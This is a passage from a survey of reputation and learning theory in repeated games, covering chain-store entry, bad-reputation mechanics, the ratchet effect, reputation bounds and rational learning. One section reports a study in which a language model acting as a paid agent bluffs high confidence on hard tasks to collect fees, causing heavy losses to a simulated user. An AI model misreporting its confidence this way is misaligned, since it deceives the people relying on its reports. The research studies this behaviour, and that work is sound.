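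To see how long the imitation lasts, rescale the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by subtracting 1 and halving. Mutual cooperation is now worth 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim −0.5. Suppose that n rounds remain and that the prober has just cooperated. An ordinary counterpart that defects earns at most 2 now and nothing later. If it cooperates, it earns at least −0.5 now, and Kreps and colleagues prove that it can expect at least q(n − 2) − 3.5 afterwards. Cooperating is certainly better if

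q(n − 2) − 4 > 2, which means n > 6/q + 2.

At q = 1/10 the bound is 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds an ordinary counterpart would play exactly like tit-for-tat for at least the first 938. During those rounds, both types retaliate if the prober defects to test them and cooperate if it cooperates. The test lowers the prober's payoff and leaves its posterior at 1/10. The bound is loose, so the imitation may last longer.

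Unlike the chain store's rivals, this prober benefits from the pooling, because its doubt about the counterpart's type keeps the counterpart cooperating. Kreps and colleagues also consider a prober that knows it faces an ordinary counterpart, when the counterpart is not sure that the prober knows. The counterpart still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive the prober. The prober pretends to be deceived, because exposing the imitation would end a profitable arrangement.

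As in the chain-store game, the outcome depends on which unusual type the prober suspects. Suppose the prober suspects only that the counterpart enjoys mutual cooperation, while everyone knows the prober's own payoffs. Kreps and colleagues report that both players then defect throughout. If both players suspect this of each other, cooperation can last, but equilibria without lasting cooperation also exist.

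### Learning only by engaging

While rivals stay out of the chain store's markets, nobody learns its type, and the store profits from their ignorance. Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) models a counterpart that wants others to know its type but drives them away by trying to look good.

The counterpart is a mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A customer gains u from the right repair and loses w from the wrong one, where w is greater than u. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes once and sees all earlier repairs, but not what those cars needed.

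Suppose that u = 1, w = 2 and the prior probability of a bad mechanic is 1/100. An honest good mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers are willing to hire the mechanic as long as that probability is at most 2/3. Eight replacements in a row would raise it to 72%, and customers would stop hiring.

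Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car also needs a new engine. The honest repair earns u = 1 but drives away all future customers. The wrong repair, a tune-up, loses w = 2 but proves the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does tune-ups. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. The tune-up is then more profitable than the honest repair if the mechanic's discount factor exceeds (u + w) ÷ (2u + w), which is 3/4 here.

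The eighth customer can foresee this. A good mechanic would do a tune-up whatever the car needed, and a bad one would replace the engine. Either repair is right half the time, so hiring the mechanic is worth −0.5 on average, and the customer stays away. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same temptation after six. The same reasoning extends back to the first customer, and nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though 99 mechanics in 100 are good. If customers do not always hire a mechanic they know to be good, some hiring can occur in equilibrium, but a good mechanic's payoff still approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

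No customer in this model has a reason to accept a loss so that later customers can learn. Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided if all parties have long-run objectives, so a prober that returns repeatedly is better placed than a series of probers that each interact once.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies what makes the market collapse in a wider class of games. The other players can decline to take part, which also prevents anyone from observing the counterpart. Every action that would attract them sometimes produces a signal that suggests a bad type, and the counterpart can make that signal rarer only by doing something that doesn't serve the other players. Letting customers see whether earlier repairs worked solves the problem only if this information is perfectly accurate.

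A large enough share of mechanics committed to honesty would prevent the collapse. In the example, customers always hire if that share exceeds 1/3. Wolitzky explains that a small share makes little difference because an ordinary good mechanic who is about to lose all future customers still gains from a needless tune-up.

Limiting what customers remember also fails to produce useful learning. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* analyses customers who see only the most recent repairs. The market still collapses if they see many repairs, and if they see few, they hire only because they never learn enough to change their decisions.

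### An AI agent that reports its own confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) models a user who learns about an AI agent only by delegating to it. For each task, the agent privately observes whether its chance of success is high or low and then reports high or low confidence. The user either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. If the user does the task herself, she does not see what the agent would have done.

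The agent's type has two parts, honesty and ability. The agent is either honest and reports truthfully, or strategic and maximises its fees. It also has either higher or lower ability, and a higher-ability agent finds a larger share of tasks easy. A single outcome can therefore move the user's beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions.

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and prove that strategic agents cannot all report truthfully in equilibrium. If all of them did, the user would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence and collect the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

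How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what one failure would do to its reputation. Suppose the user delegates only after a confident report. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. Now suppose a failure would lose her trust and a success would keep it. The agent then bluffs on every hard task if the weight it gives to the current fee, relative to the next round's fee, exceeds the probability of failing a hard task. Otherwise it bluffs only some of the time.

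Reporting low confidence can also protect an agent, because the user then keeps the task and never sees the agent fail. In some equilibria, strategic agents report low confidence even on easy tasks. This requires the user to treat low confidence as a better sign than high confidence, and she will do so only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. In cases where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72%. The model's stated expectations help explain the gap. On average, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report at 68%, although she was certain to.

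In a separate test, the model had to judge its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when the experimenters just asked for it, and by 0.192 when it played the game. Its reports were also less informative in the game, where the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

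Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm by combining the reporting behaviour from the first experiment with a simulated user. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could recover only 29% of that loss, because the agent sends the same report for many easy and hard tasks.

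These results assume that the user never delegates in order to learn. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a forward-looking user would experiment, which would make it harder for the agent to avoid observation. The user would then have to bear the consequences of some failures herself.

### The ratchet effect

A counterpart has a further reason to hide its type if the prober will use the information against it. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) study a central planner that sets terms for a firm, observes its output and then revises the terms. High output reveals that the firm is productive and leads to more demanding terms in the next period, so a productive firm may hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. It also appears in factories, where piece-rate workers may hold back because they expect management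 to cut the rate if they earn too much.

A small example shows how the planner's ability to revise the terms can prevent it from learning the firm's type. A productive firm can make one unit at a cost of 1 or two units at a total cost of 4. For an unproductive firm, these costs are 3 and 7. The planner wants two units from a productive firm and one from an unproductive firm, and either firm may refuse an offer.

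If they meet only once, the planner can offer 3 for one unit and slightly more than 6 for two. The productive firm would earn 2 from either contract if the second paid exactly 6, so the small addition makes it choose two units. The unproductive firm would lose almost 1 by making two units, so it makes one. The planner learns the type from the firm's choice. Any gap between the two payments that is more than 3 and less than 4 would have this effect.

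Now there is also a second period, which matters to the firm as much as the first. If the planner has learned that the firm is productive, it will offer only 4 for two units in the second period, which leaves no profit. If it thinks the firm is unproductive, it will offer 3 for one unit, and a productive firm that passed as unproductive would earn 2. In the first period, a productive firm will therefore choose two units only if they pay at least 5 more than one unit. But an unproductive firm will also make two units if they pay more than 4 extra, and it can then refuse the second-period offer. So no pair of payments for these two outputs fully separates the types.

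If the firm discounts the second period by a factor δ, the productive firm requires a difference of 3 + 2δ. The planner can therefore separate the types if δ is no more than 1/2.

The planner could also learn the firm's type by accepting a worse arrangement in the first period. Suppose it offers 6 for two units and does not buy single units. A productive firm earns 2 by accepting, the same as by waiting and passing as unproductive in the second period, so a small bonus is again enough to make it accept. An unproductive firm would lose money by accepting, so it produces nothing. This separates the types, but the planner gives up the unit it would otherwise have bought from an unproductive firm. Freixas and colleagues similarly find that a planner may choose terms that would be wasteful in a single period because they induce the firm to reveal its type.

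With a continuous range of types, no first-period terms can fully separate them. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) proves this for a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not its underlying efficiency or its effort. If each type did reveal itself, a firm could imitate one that was slightly less efficient. Because each firm has already chosen its best contract, imitating a type that is 0.01 less efficient would lose it only on the order of 0.0001 in the first period. In the second period, however, the regulator would overestimate the firm's costs by the full 0.01, and the firm would keep the difference. Unless the firm places almost no value on the second period, it will prefer to imitate the less efficient type.

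Longer relationships do not always reveal more. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri model an employer and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. When both are extremely patient, the result depends on the employer's prior belief about the worker. If the employer thinks the worker is unlikely to be productive, it offers a contract that both types accept and never learns which type it has hired. If it thinks the worker is likely to be productive, it dismisses an unproductive worker at the start.

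In the chain-store game, a weak incumbent imitates a stronger type because entrants avoid strong incumbents, whereas a productive firm imitates a less productive one because the planner demands more from productive firms. To judge which way a counterpart is likely to distort its behaviour, a prober has to consider what the counterpart expects the prober to do with the answer.

### Promising not to use the answer

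A prober that can commit to its terms in advance can still get its counterpart to reveal its type. In the two-period example, the planner could commit to offering 3 for one unit and slightly more than 6 for two in both periods, whatever the firm chooses first. The productive firm then loses nothing by revealing itself, so it makes two units from the start. Laffont and Tirole prove that a regulator that can commit this way does best to repeat the one-period terms and ignore what it learned in the first period.

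The promise has to be binding, because the planner will want to break it. After the first period, the planner knows that a productive firm would accept 4 for two units, but it has agreed to pay more than 6. A firm that expects the planner to break the promise will hide its type, as it would without one.

Laffont and Tirole doubt that such commitments are usually available, because one government cannot bind the next and a contract cannot easily cover unforeseen tasks or technologies. A weaker commitment may be enough, though. They cite a model by David Baron and David Besanko in which the regulator may revise its terms but must treat the firm fairly, while the firm commits to staying. In that model, the types can separate in the first period.

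Even with a binding promise, the planner must pay for the information. It gains from having the productive firm make two units instead of one, but it must leave that firm a profit of at least 2 in every period.

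## Later reputation theorems: predicting behaviour without learning the type

A prober that cannot run a revealing test may not need one, because a forecast of the counterpart's behaviour may be enough. To work out what observers learn, Kreps and Wilson had to solve the whole game, with two particular types, known payoffs and a known last round. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) avoided most of these requirements. They proved a limit on how often a counterpart that keeps doing the same thing can surprise observers, without solving for the equilibrium.

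In their setting, the counterpart plays forever and meets a new observer in each round. Each observer cares only about its own round but sees all the counterpart's earlier actions. The counterpart is either a *normal* type, which maximises its discounted payoff, or one of possibly many commitment types. One commitment type always plays the *Stackelberg action*, the action the normal type would choose if it could publicly bind itself to a single action. Observers give this commitment type a prior probability μ*, which can be tiny but not zero.

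Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the theory with a firm that chooses its level of effort while a customer chooses between a custom and a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Custom product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single encounter the firm chooses low effort and the customer buys the standard product. The customer prefers the custom product if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. A firm that could commit to an effort level in advance would therefore choose high effort and earn 2.

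### At most 43 surprises

Suppose the firm makes high effort in every round. Let π_t be the probability that the customer in round t gives to high effort, taking all the possible types into account, and let μ_t be the probability she gives to the commitment type. That type makes high effort for certain, so by Bayes' rule

μ_(t+1) = μ_t ÷ π_t.

High effort raises the firm's reputation, and raises it more when customers expected it less. Applying the rule from round 1 to round t gives

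μ_(t+1) = μ* ÷ (π_1 × π_2 × … × π_t).

The left side is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the product on the right can never fall below μ*. If n of the forecasts are π or lower, the product is at most π^n. Hence π^n is at least μ*, and taking logarithms gives

n ≤ ln μ* ÷ ln π.

Manea's *Reputation* (2016) gives the same proof for any game of this kind. With a prior of μ* = 0.01 and π = 0.9, the ratio ln μ*/ln π is 43.7, so customers can give high effort a probability of 90% or less in at most 43 rounds, however long the game lasts. They can give it 50% or less in at most 6. With a prior of one in a million, these limits rise only to 131 and 19.

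These rounds need not come first. If customers expect both types to exert high effort for the first thousand rounds, none of the 43 occurs in that time, and all may come later. A prober therefore cannot wait 43 rounds and then rely on its forecasts.

The limit matters to the firm because customers can refuse the custom product only in the 6 rounds when they doubt high effort. The firm earns 0 in those rounds and 2 in all the others. Even if the 6 rounds come first, its average discounted payoff is 2δ^6, which is 1.88 at δ = 0.99. A normal firm could also exert high effort in every round, so it earns at least that much in every Nash equilibrium. If customers knew it was normal, a patient firm could earn anything from 1 to 2.

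The bound holds whatever other types the customers consider possible. This partly answers the complaint that reputation results depend on which unusual type the theorist adds, but the customers must still think the firm might be a type that always exerts high effort.

### A correct forecast and a hidden type

In one equilibrium, the normal firm makes high effort in every round, just as the commitment type does. If it ever lapsed, customers would know it was normal and buy the standard product from then on, and the firm would make low effort. A lapse would gain the firm 1 once and lose it 1 in every later round, so it never lapses if δ is at least 1/2. Customers correctly forecast high effort with certainty from the first round on, but their posterior for the commitment type stays at 1%.

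As Wolitzky puts it, repeating the action convinces observers that the counterpart will keep playing it, but not necessarily that the counterpart is committed to it. The customers in this example only need to expect continued high effort. But a prober would learn nothing from a thousand rounds of high effort about how the firm would behave under different incentives, such as shortly before a known closing date.

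The lemma also applies only if the counterpart keeps playing the action. It does not imply that a normal type will do so in equilibrium.

Finally, the lemma helps little when observers must engage with the counterpart to see what it does, as with Ely and Välimäki's mechanic. In one equilibrium that Mailath and Samuelson describe, customers expect low effort and never buy, even though the firm might be committed to high effort.

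### Noisy signals and the end of a reputation

Now suppose customers see only a review, which is good with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. Economists call this *imperfect monitoring*. Mailath and Samuelson extend the lemma to such cases using a proof by Olivier Gossner that adds up the customers' forecasting errors. The error in a round is the average log likelihood ratio between the true probabilities and the customer's forecast, which was 0.26 per round in the example with actions A and B. If the firm always chooses high effort, the expected total error over the whole game is at most −ln μ*, or 4.6 for a prior of 0.01.

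A customer who thinks high effort is no more likely than low effort expects a good review at most half the time, but the true figure is two thirds. Her error is at least 0.057. The expected number of rounds with such a customer is therefore at most 4.6 ÷ 0.057, or about 81, compared with a maximum of 6 when effort is visible. A patient firm with δ = 0.999 still earns at least 1.84 in every equilibrium.

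In the long run, however, noise exposes a normal type. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove this under four conditions:

- Every signal can follow every action.
- With enough signals, observers could identify any action that the counterpart kept repeating.
- Observers have only one best response to the commitment action.
- The commitment action and that response are not an equilibrium of the stage game.

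The firm with reviews meets all four, because it would prefer low effort whenever customers buy the custom product. If the firm is normal, customers' posterior probability that it is the commitment type falls to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see when behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. Suppose the normal firm always made high effort at some reputation. Both types would then behave alike, so a review would reveal nothing about the type and leave the reputation unchanged. The next customer would act the same way after a good or bad review, and the normal firm would have no reason to make high effort. It must therefore make low effort at least some of the time. This makes its reviews slightly worse on average than a committed firm's, and customers eventually notice the difference.

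The general proof allows behaviour to depend on the whole history and works by contradiction. If the posterior settled above zero, customers would have to expect the same behaviour from both types, and would buy the custom product in every round. By then their beliefs would have almost stopped moving, so a single bad review would barely change them. The firm sees the same reviews and would know this. It could gain 1 by making low effort, with almost no harm to its reputation, so it would make low effort, contrary to what the customers expect.

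When customers can see effort, a single lapse reveals that the firm is normal, and the firm can lose all its future business. With noisy reviews, customers cannot punish so precisely, because a firm that always exerts high effort still gets a bad review a third of the time. The theorem can also apply to visible actions if the commitment type randomises. If that type exerts high effort three quarters of the time, seeing low effort once does not rule it out.

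This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's result, because a discounted payoff depends mostly on the early rounds. They show that, for a given prior, a sufficiently patient firm does well when its payoff is measured from the start. Cripps and colleagues fix both the prior and the firm's patience and study what happens after a very long time. Under a further technical condition, they find equilibria in which a patient firm begins with a long spell of mostly high effort and, with probability close to 1, eventually switches to low effort forever.

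### Why the theorem sets no deadline

The original theorem leaves open whether there is a limit, common to all equilibria, on how long a reputation can last. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that there is. For any small ε, there is a round T after which, in every equilibrium, a normal type's reputation stays below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε. The proof is by contradiction and gives no way of calculating T.

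The wait can be long. In the example with reviews, a firm that customers knew to be normal would make low effort in every round and earn 1. With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.999, the firm earns at least 1.84. Suppose customers always became practically certain of its type within 100 rounds. Those rounds carry less than a tenth of the total weight, so even if the firm earned the maximum of 3 throughout them and about 1 afterwards, its average would be only 1.2, below the minimum of 1.84. Customers therefore cannot reliably identify a normal firm within 100 rounds in any equilibrium, and the more patient the firm is, the longer they may have to wait. A prober may have to decide whether to trust its counterpart long before it has the evidence that the theorem guarantees.

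### A prober that stays in the game

The observers so far have each played one round. In their second paper, Cripps and colleagues extend the result to a single observer that plays every round and whose beliefs the counterpart cannot see. The counterpart may then not know when it can lapse with little consequence. Cripps and colleagues show that if the observer acts as though convinced it faces the commitment type, the counterpart eventually infers this from the signals and begins to lapse.

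Forecasting is harder for an observer that stays, because it needs to know how the counterpart would respond to moves that it has not made. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, give an example in which both players see each other's actions perfectly. The counterpart chooses the row and the prober chooses the column:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
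| C | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |

The prober thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the counterpart always plays C. Both players are very patient. In one equilibrium, the counterpart plays C in every round, and a public coin toss decides whether the prober plays c or d. Each earns 1 on average, although each would earn 2 if the prober always played c.

The prober follows the coin because a normal counterpart would treat it worse if it did not. It forecasts C correctly in every round, but its posterior for the commitment type stays at one in a thousand. It could separate the types by playing c when the coin prescribes d, since only the normal type would retaliate. But the odds are 999 to 1 that the counterpart is normal, so the probe is not worth the likely retaliation.

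Noise can solve this problem. Celentani and colleagues suppose that the counterpart sees only an imperfect signal of the prober's action, and that any signal can follow any action. The counterpart then sometimes reacts as if the prober had done something else, so the prober sees responses to moves it never made. Over time, the counterpart has to carry out each of its rewards and punishments, so the prober learns its full strategy. Any amount of noise is enough in principle, but the counterpart must be more patient when there is less noise.

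In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim −1. Each intended action turns into the other with probability 0.05. The counterpart earns about 1.4 in every equilibrium if the prober is patient, the counterpart is much more patient, and the prober considers a wide enough range of commitment types. The counterpart could get this by alternating between cooperation and defection while the prober always cooperates. The prober would then earn 0.05, no more than if both players always tried to defect. Obeying is still the prober's best response because it has learned how the counterpart punishes disobedience.

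No such result holds in general if the two sides are equally patient. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Cripps and Thomas about a game in which both players earn 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each player has some probability of being committed to B, but if these probabilities are small enough and the players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. The difficulty is that the number of rounds one player will spend persuading the other rises in proportion to how much persuasion the other needs.

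### Types that change

All of these theorems assume that the counterpart keeps the same type forever. Cripps and colleagues take their result to imply that a model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing uncertainty about the type. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies one such process, in which, after each round, a new type drawn from the original prior replaces the old one with small probability ρ.

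The prober then needs an extra step between rounds. If its posterior for the commitment type is p after seeing an action, its belief about the next round is

(1 − ρ)p + ρμ*.

With ρ = 0.001 and μ* = 0.01, this probability never falls below one in 100,000 or rises above 99.901%. A counterpart can therefore recover its reputation after customers have found it out, and even a perfect record leaves some doubt. Old evidence also loses value, because there is only about a 37% chance that the type has not been redrawn since an action observed a thousand rounds ago.

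According to Wolitzky, replacement means that the counterpart can expect, at any point in the game, at least the payoff that Levine and Fudenberg's bound would give in a new game with a prior of ρμ*. In the example with visible effort, a new game with that prior would allow 16 rounds of doubt instead of 6. Even rare replacement therefore makes building a reputation worthwhile at any time.

An agent would change type in this sense if its developer replaced its underlying model. But the result assumes that replacements arrive at a constant rate, regardless of what the agent has done, and that each new type is drawn from the same prior as the old one. Software updates may not satisfy either assumption.

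### Observers with short memories

Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which observers see only the last K rounds, and the counterpart gains more from exploiting them when they trust it more. Their trust grows with the time since the last exploitation. A normal counterpart's record looks best when all K visible rounds are free of exploitation, and at that point it always exploits its observers, which restarts the cycle.

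A clean record can also predict high effort. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023), customers see how often a seller chose low effort in its last K sales, but not in which order. The seller gains less from low effort when customers trust it than when they don't. So a seller that would find it worthwhile to restore a lost reputation when trust is low would not give it up when trust is high. A normal seller with a clean record therefore chooses low effort in at most one round of the whole game. Customers who see a clean record can be nearly certain of high effort, even if they see only one past sale.

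Longer records can make this seller behave worse. Suppose customers buy if they expect high effort with probability at least 80%, and a normal seller exerts low effort once every K rounds. A customer who sees one lapse learns that the seller is not the committed type, but this doesn't tell her when the next lapse is due. With K = 10, she puts the chance of a lapse on her purchase at about 1 in 10 and buys, so the seller can go on lapsing. With K = 3, the chance would be about a third and she would refuse.

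Jehiel and Samuelson (2012), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, consider observers who make a similar error even though they see the full sequence. These observers know how each type plays on average but don't recognise how its play varies over time, so they in effect assume stationarity. If a seller lapses every tenth round, such an observer would expect high effort with 90% probability in every round, including the tenth.

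### Records that the counterpart can erase

In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023), the counterpart is a firm that controls its own record. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality and can erase a bad result, which costs less than supplying high quality. Consumers see the results that remain but not how many are missing. Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis, who found that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although many buyers were dissatisfied.

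Since opportunistic firms can remove their bad results, consumers have to judge a firm by the length of its good record. Suppose that 90% of firms are honest and that each firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing after each round. At a random moment, only about 1% of honest firms have records shorter than ten rounds. If all the opportunistic firms had such short records, a firm with a short record would have only about an 8% chance of being honest.

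New firms therefore start with a poor reputation. Building a good one takes longer when firms live longer, because consumers then expect honest firms to have longer records. But an opportunistic firm could cheat, erase the result and keep its present position, so it will supply high quality only if each addition to its record substantially improves its prospects. Those prospects have an upper limit, so only a limited number of such improvements are possible.

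If firms live long enough, these two requirements conflict, and some opportunistic firms must reveal their type in equilibrium. A firm that does so earns almost nothing from then on, so it must have expected little from continuing to build a reputation. Pei proves that the opportunistic firm's average payoff is then close to the lowest that consumers can hold it to, even if only a small share of firms are opportunistic. Letting honest firms commit to disclosing only part of their records does not raise this payoff above what an opportunistic firm would earn if consumers saw no records.

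The software agents that Gatta and colleagues considered can easily replace their identities, so they could discard a whole record at once. Pei's model does not cover that case, but there too a short clean record might belong either to a newcomer or to an agent hiding past bad behaviour.

### Learning that becomes arbitrarily slow

Even with accurate records, observers may learn too slowly for the information to be useful. In Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), each buyer sees what all earlier buyers chose but only the seller's last K actions. Pei has in mind markets such as malaria drugs in developing countries, where formal records are poor and people rely on what others buy.

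In one of Pei's equilibria with K = 1, buyers begin by distrusting the seller. After low quality, the next buyer does not trust it. After high quality, the next buyer trusts it with a small probability r. Once any buyer has trusted the seller, later buyers do too, and the seller supplies high quality. In Pei's example, high quality costs the seller 1 in the current round, and the trusting phase is worth 2 per round. The seller is therefore willing to supply high quality during the distrusting phase if r is roughly (1 − δ) ÷ (2δ). This is about 0.5% at δ = 0.99 and 0.05% at δ = 0.999, so a seller that always supplied high quality would wait an average of about 200 and 2,000 rounds, respectively, for a buyer to trust it.

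A more patient seller needs less encouragement, so buyers can respond less to its actions, and later buyers learn less about the seller from those buyers' choices. The speed of learning is always positive but approaches zero as δ approaches 1. Levine and Fudenberg's lemma does not rule this out because it applies only when every observer sees the whole record. Equilibria of this kind can still exist when buyers see a larger but limited number of past actions.

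When the seller has two possible actions, a private signal about its current action does rule them out if the signal sometimes proves high quality. Suppose an inspector checks 5% of products and gives the good ones an unforgeable certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate knows that the product is good, however pessimistic she was before. If the inspector instead put warnings on bad products, the absence of a warning would multiply the odds of high quality by only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which would not persuade a buyer who was nearly certain of low quality. Pei finds that certificates guarantee a patient seller a high return on its reputation, while warnings alone do not.

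## Theorems on learning about an opponent that also learns

In the reputation models, observers know how each type would behave at every stage, because the equilibrium specifies it. Two agents that meet for the first time lack this knowledge, and each may change its behaviour while it studies the other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that such agents can still learn to predict each other. In its model, players repeat a game forever and see each other's past actions. Each player knows its own payoffs and has a prior over the strategies the others might use. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its current beliefs.

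A *strategy* here gives the probability of each action after every possible history. This definition includes learning. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, points out that a player's prior, its method of updating and its way of choosing together determine what it will do after any history. Its strategy therefore stays the same even though its actions may keep changing. In this sense, a learning counterpart is a reactive counterpart whose rule depends on the whole history.

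### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's result assumes that each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. A slightly weaker condition, *absolute continuity*, is also enough. It requires that players not give zero probability to any event that has positive probability under the strategies actually played. Under either condition, each player's forecasts of future play become accurate with probability 1.

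Much as in Levine and Fudenberg's limit on surprises, the prior probability that a prober assigns to the other player's true strategy limits the expected total of the prober's forecasting errors, so the errors must eventually become small. Because each player responds optimally to nearly correct forecasts, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) proved that play may still stay far from that of any exact equilibrium.

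A player can forecast accurately without learning how the counterpart would respond to an action that nobody takes. Consider the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each player thinks there is a 60% chance the other is a grim trigger player and a 40% chance it cooperates unconditionally. Defecting in every round would earn an average of 5 against an unconditional cooperator and 1.4 against a grim trigger player, or 2.84 overall. Cooperating earns 3, so both players cooperate.

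Now suppose that neither player would retaliate. Each assigned a prior of 40% to the other being this type, so the grain-of-truth condition holds, and both forecast cooperation correctly from the first round. But their posteriors stay at 60% and 40% forever, and neither discovers that it could earn 5 by defecting. The play is still consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because it is identical to the play of two grim trigger players, whose strategies form an equilibrium.

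The grain of truth is also harder to guarantee than it sounds. A prober might treat every possible sequence of the counterpart's actions, A or B in each round, as equally likely in order to be open-minded, but Nachbar (2003) notes in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that this is equivalent to being certain that the counterpart tosses a fair coin each round. After a thousand As in a row, the prober would still give the next A a probability of one half. Although its prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability, it gives each individual infinite sequence a probability of zero.

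### When the best response falls outside the beliefs

With a more natural prior, each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability q in every round, independently of the past, and puts weight on all values of q. If the counterpart did this, the prober's forecasts would become accurate. But a prober that optimises plays whichever action looks better given its current estimate of q, so it plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, depending on what it has seen. The counterpart does the same, so each follows a strategy that the other considers impossible, and each, as Nachbar puts it, seems to be certain that it is the more sophisticated of the two.

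Nachbar proved that this conflict arises for a large class of games, whatever the players believe. No set of strategies can satisfy all of these conditions:

- *Learnability:* if the players use any strategies in the set, each learns to predict the other.
- *Consistency:* each player has a strategy in the set that is a best response to its own beliefs.
- *Diversity:* if the set contains a strategy for one player, it also contains a strategy for the other that nearly always gives a chosen reply to the first player's action, such as the opposite of it.

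Matching pennies, in which the prober wins if the two coins match, shows why. For any strategy the prober might use, the diversity condition ensures that the set includes a counterpart strategy that nearly always mismatches it, which Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. By learnability, a prober facing the evil twin would learn to predict it and then see a reason to abandon the original strategy. So no strategy in the set is a best response to beliefs that allow for all the strategies in it.

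The conflict remains even if players can randomise and accept nearly optimal payoffs. It disappears in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting in every round is a best response to any fixed q.

### Foster and Young's argument

Nachbar's theorem restricts what players may believe. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young dropped this restriction and asked whether any learning rule could succeed.

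They begin with a version of matching pennies that two people, A and B, play once a day for small prizes. If both choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A chooses heads and B chooses tails, A buys B a coke. In the remaining case, A buys B a bag of chips. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other values each prize. Suppose for now that they care only about today's outcome. The argument then runs as follows:

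1. If A's forecast makes one action even slightly better than the other, A plays that action for certain.
2. If B is a good forecaster, B gives this action a probability close to 1. B then also has a clearly better action and plays it for certain.
3. One of the forecasts must now be wrong. A wants to match and B wants to mismatch, so no pair of certain actions is best for both. Good forecasts on both sides therefore require at least one player to randomise.
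4. A player randomises only if its two actions are exactly equally good. Suppose the first ten days lead B to expect heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if 0.127 × (buying the cone) + 0.873 × (eating the chips) = 0.127 × (drinking the coke) + 0.873 × (buying the shake), where each bracket stands for the value B places on that outcome.
5. B's forecast can depend only on past actions and initial beliefs. Ten days allow 4^10 different histories, so B could have arrived at no more than about a million different forecasts. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy the equation for any of these forecasts is zero.

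The same holds on every other day, so at least one of the players always forecasts badly. Acting on a good prediction gives the opponent a reason to do something else, and only exact indifference could prevent this.

Players who care about the future could use more elaborate strategies, such as a fixed pattern of rewards and punishments, and these might be predictable. Foster and Young rule this out when the payoffs differ only slightly from those of ordinary matching pennies. If both players learned to predict, both forecasts would have to be nearly right for a long run of rounds. Each player can secure about zero by tossing a coin, and their payoffs nearly sum to zero, so neither can expect to earn much more than zero. If one player were very likely to choose a particular action, the other could exploit this and earn more. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the run.

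To do so, a player must be indifferent between playing heads for the whole run and playing tails for the whole run, with the best continuation after each. Suppose both of the player's payoffs from heads rise by the same amount while its payoffs from tails stay fixed. If the run is long enough, repeating heads steadily becomes better relative to repeating tails, so at most one value of the average payoff from heads makes the two plans equal. As before, the chance of drawing exactly that value is zero.

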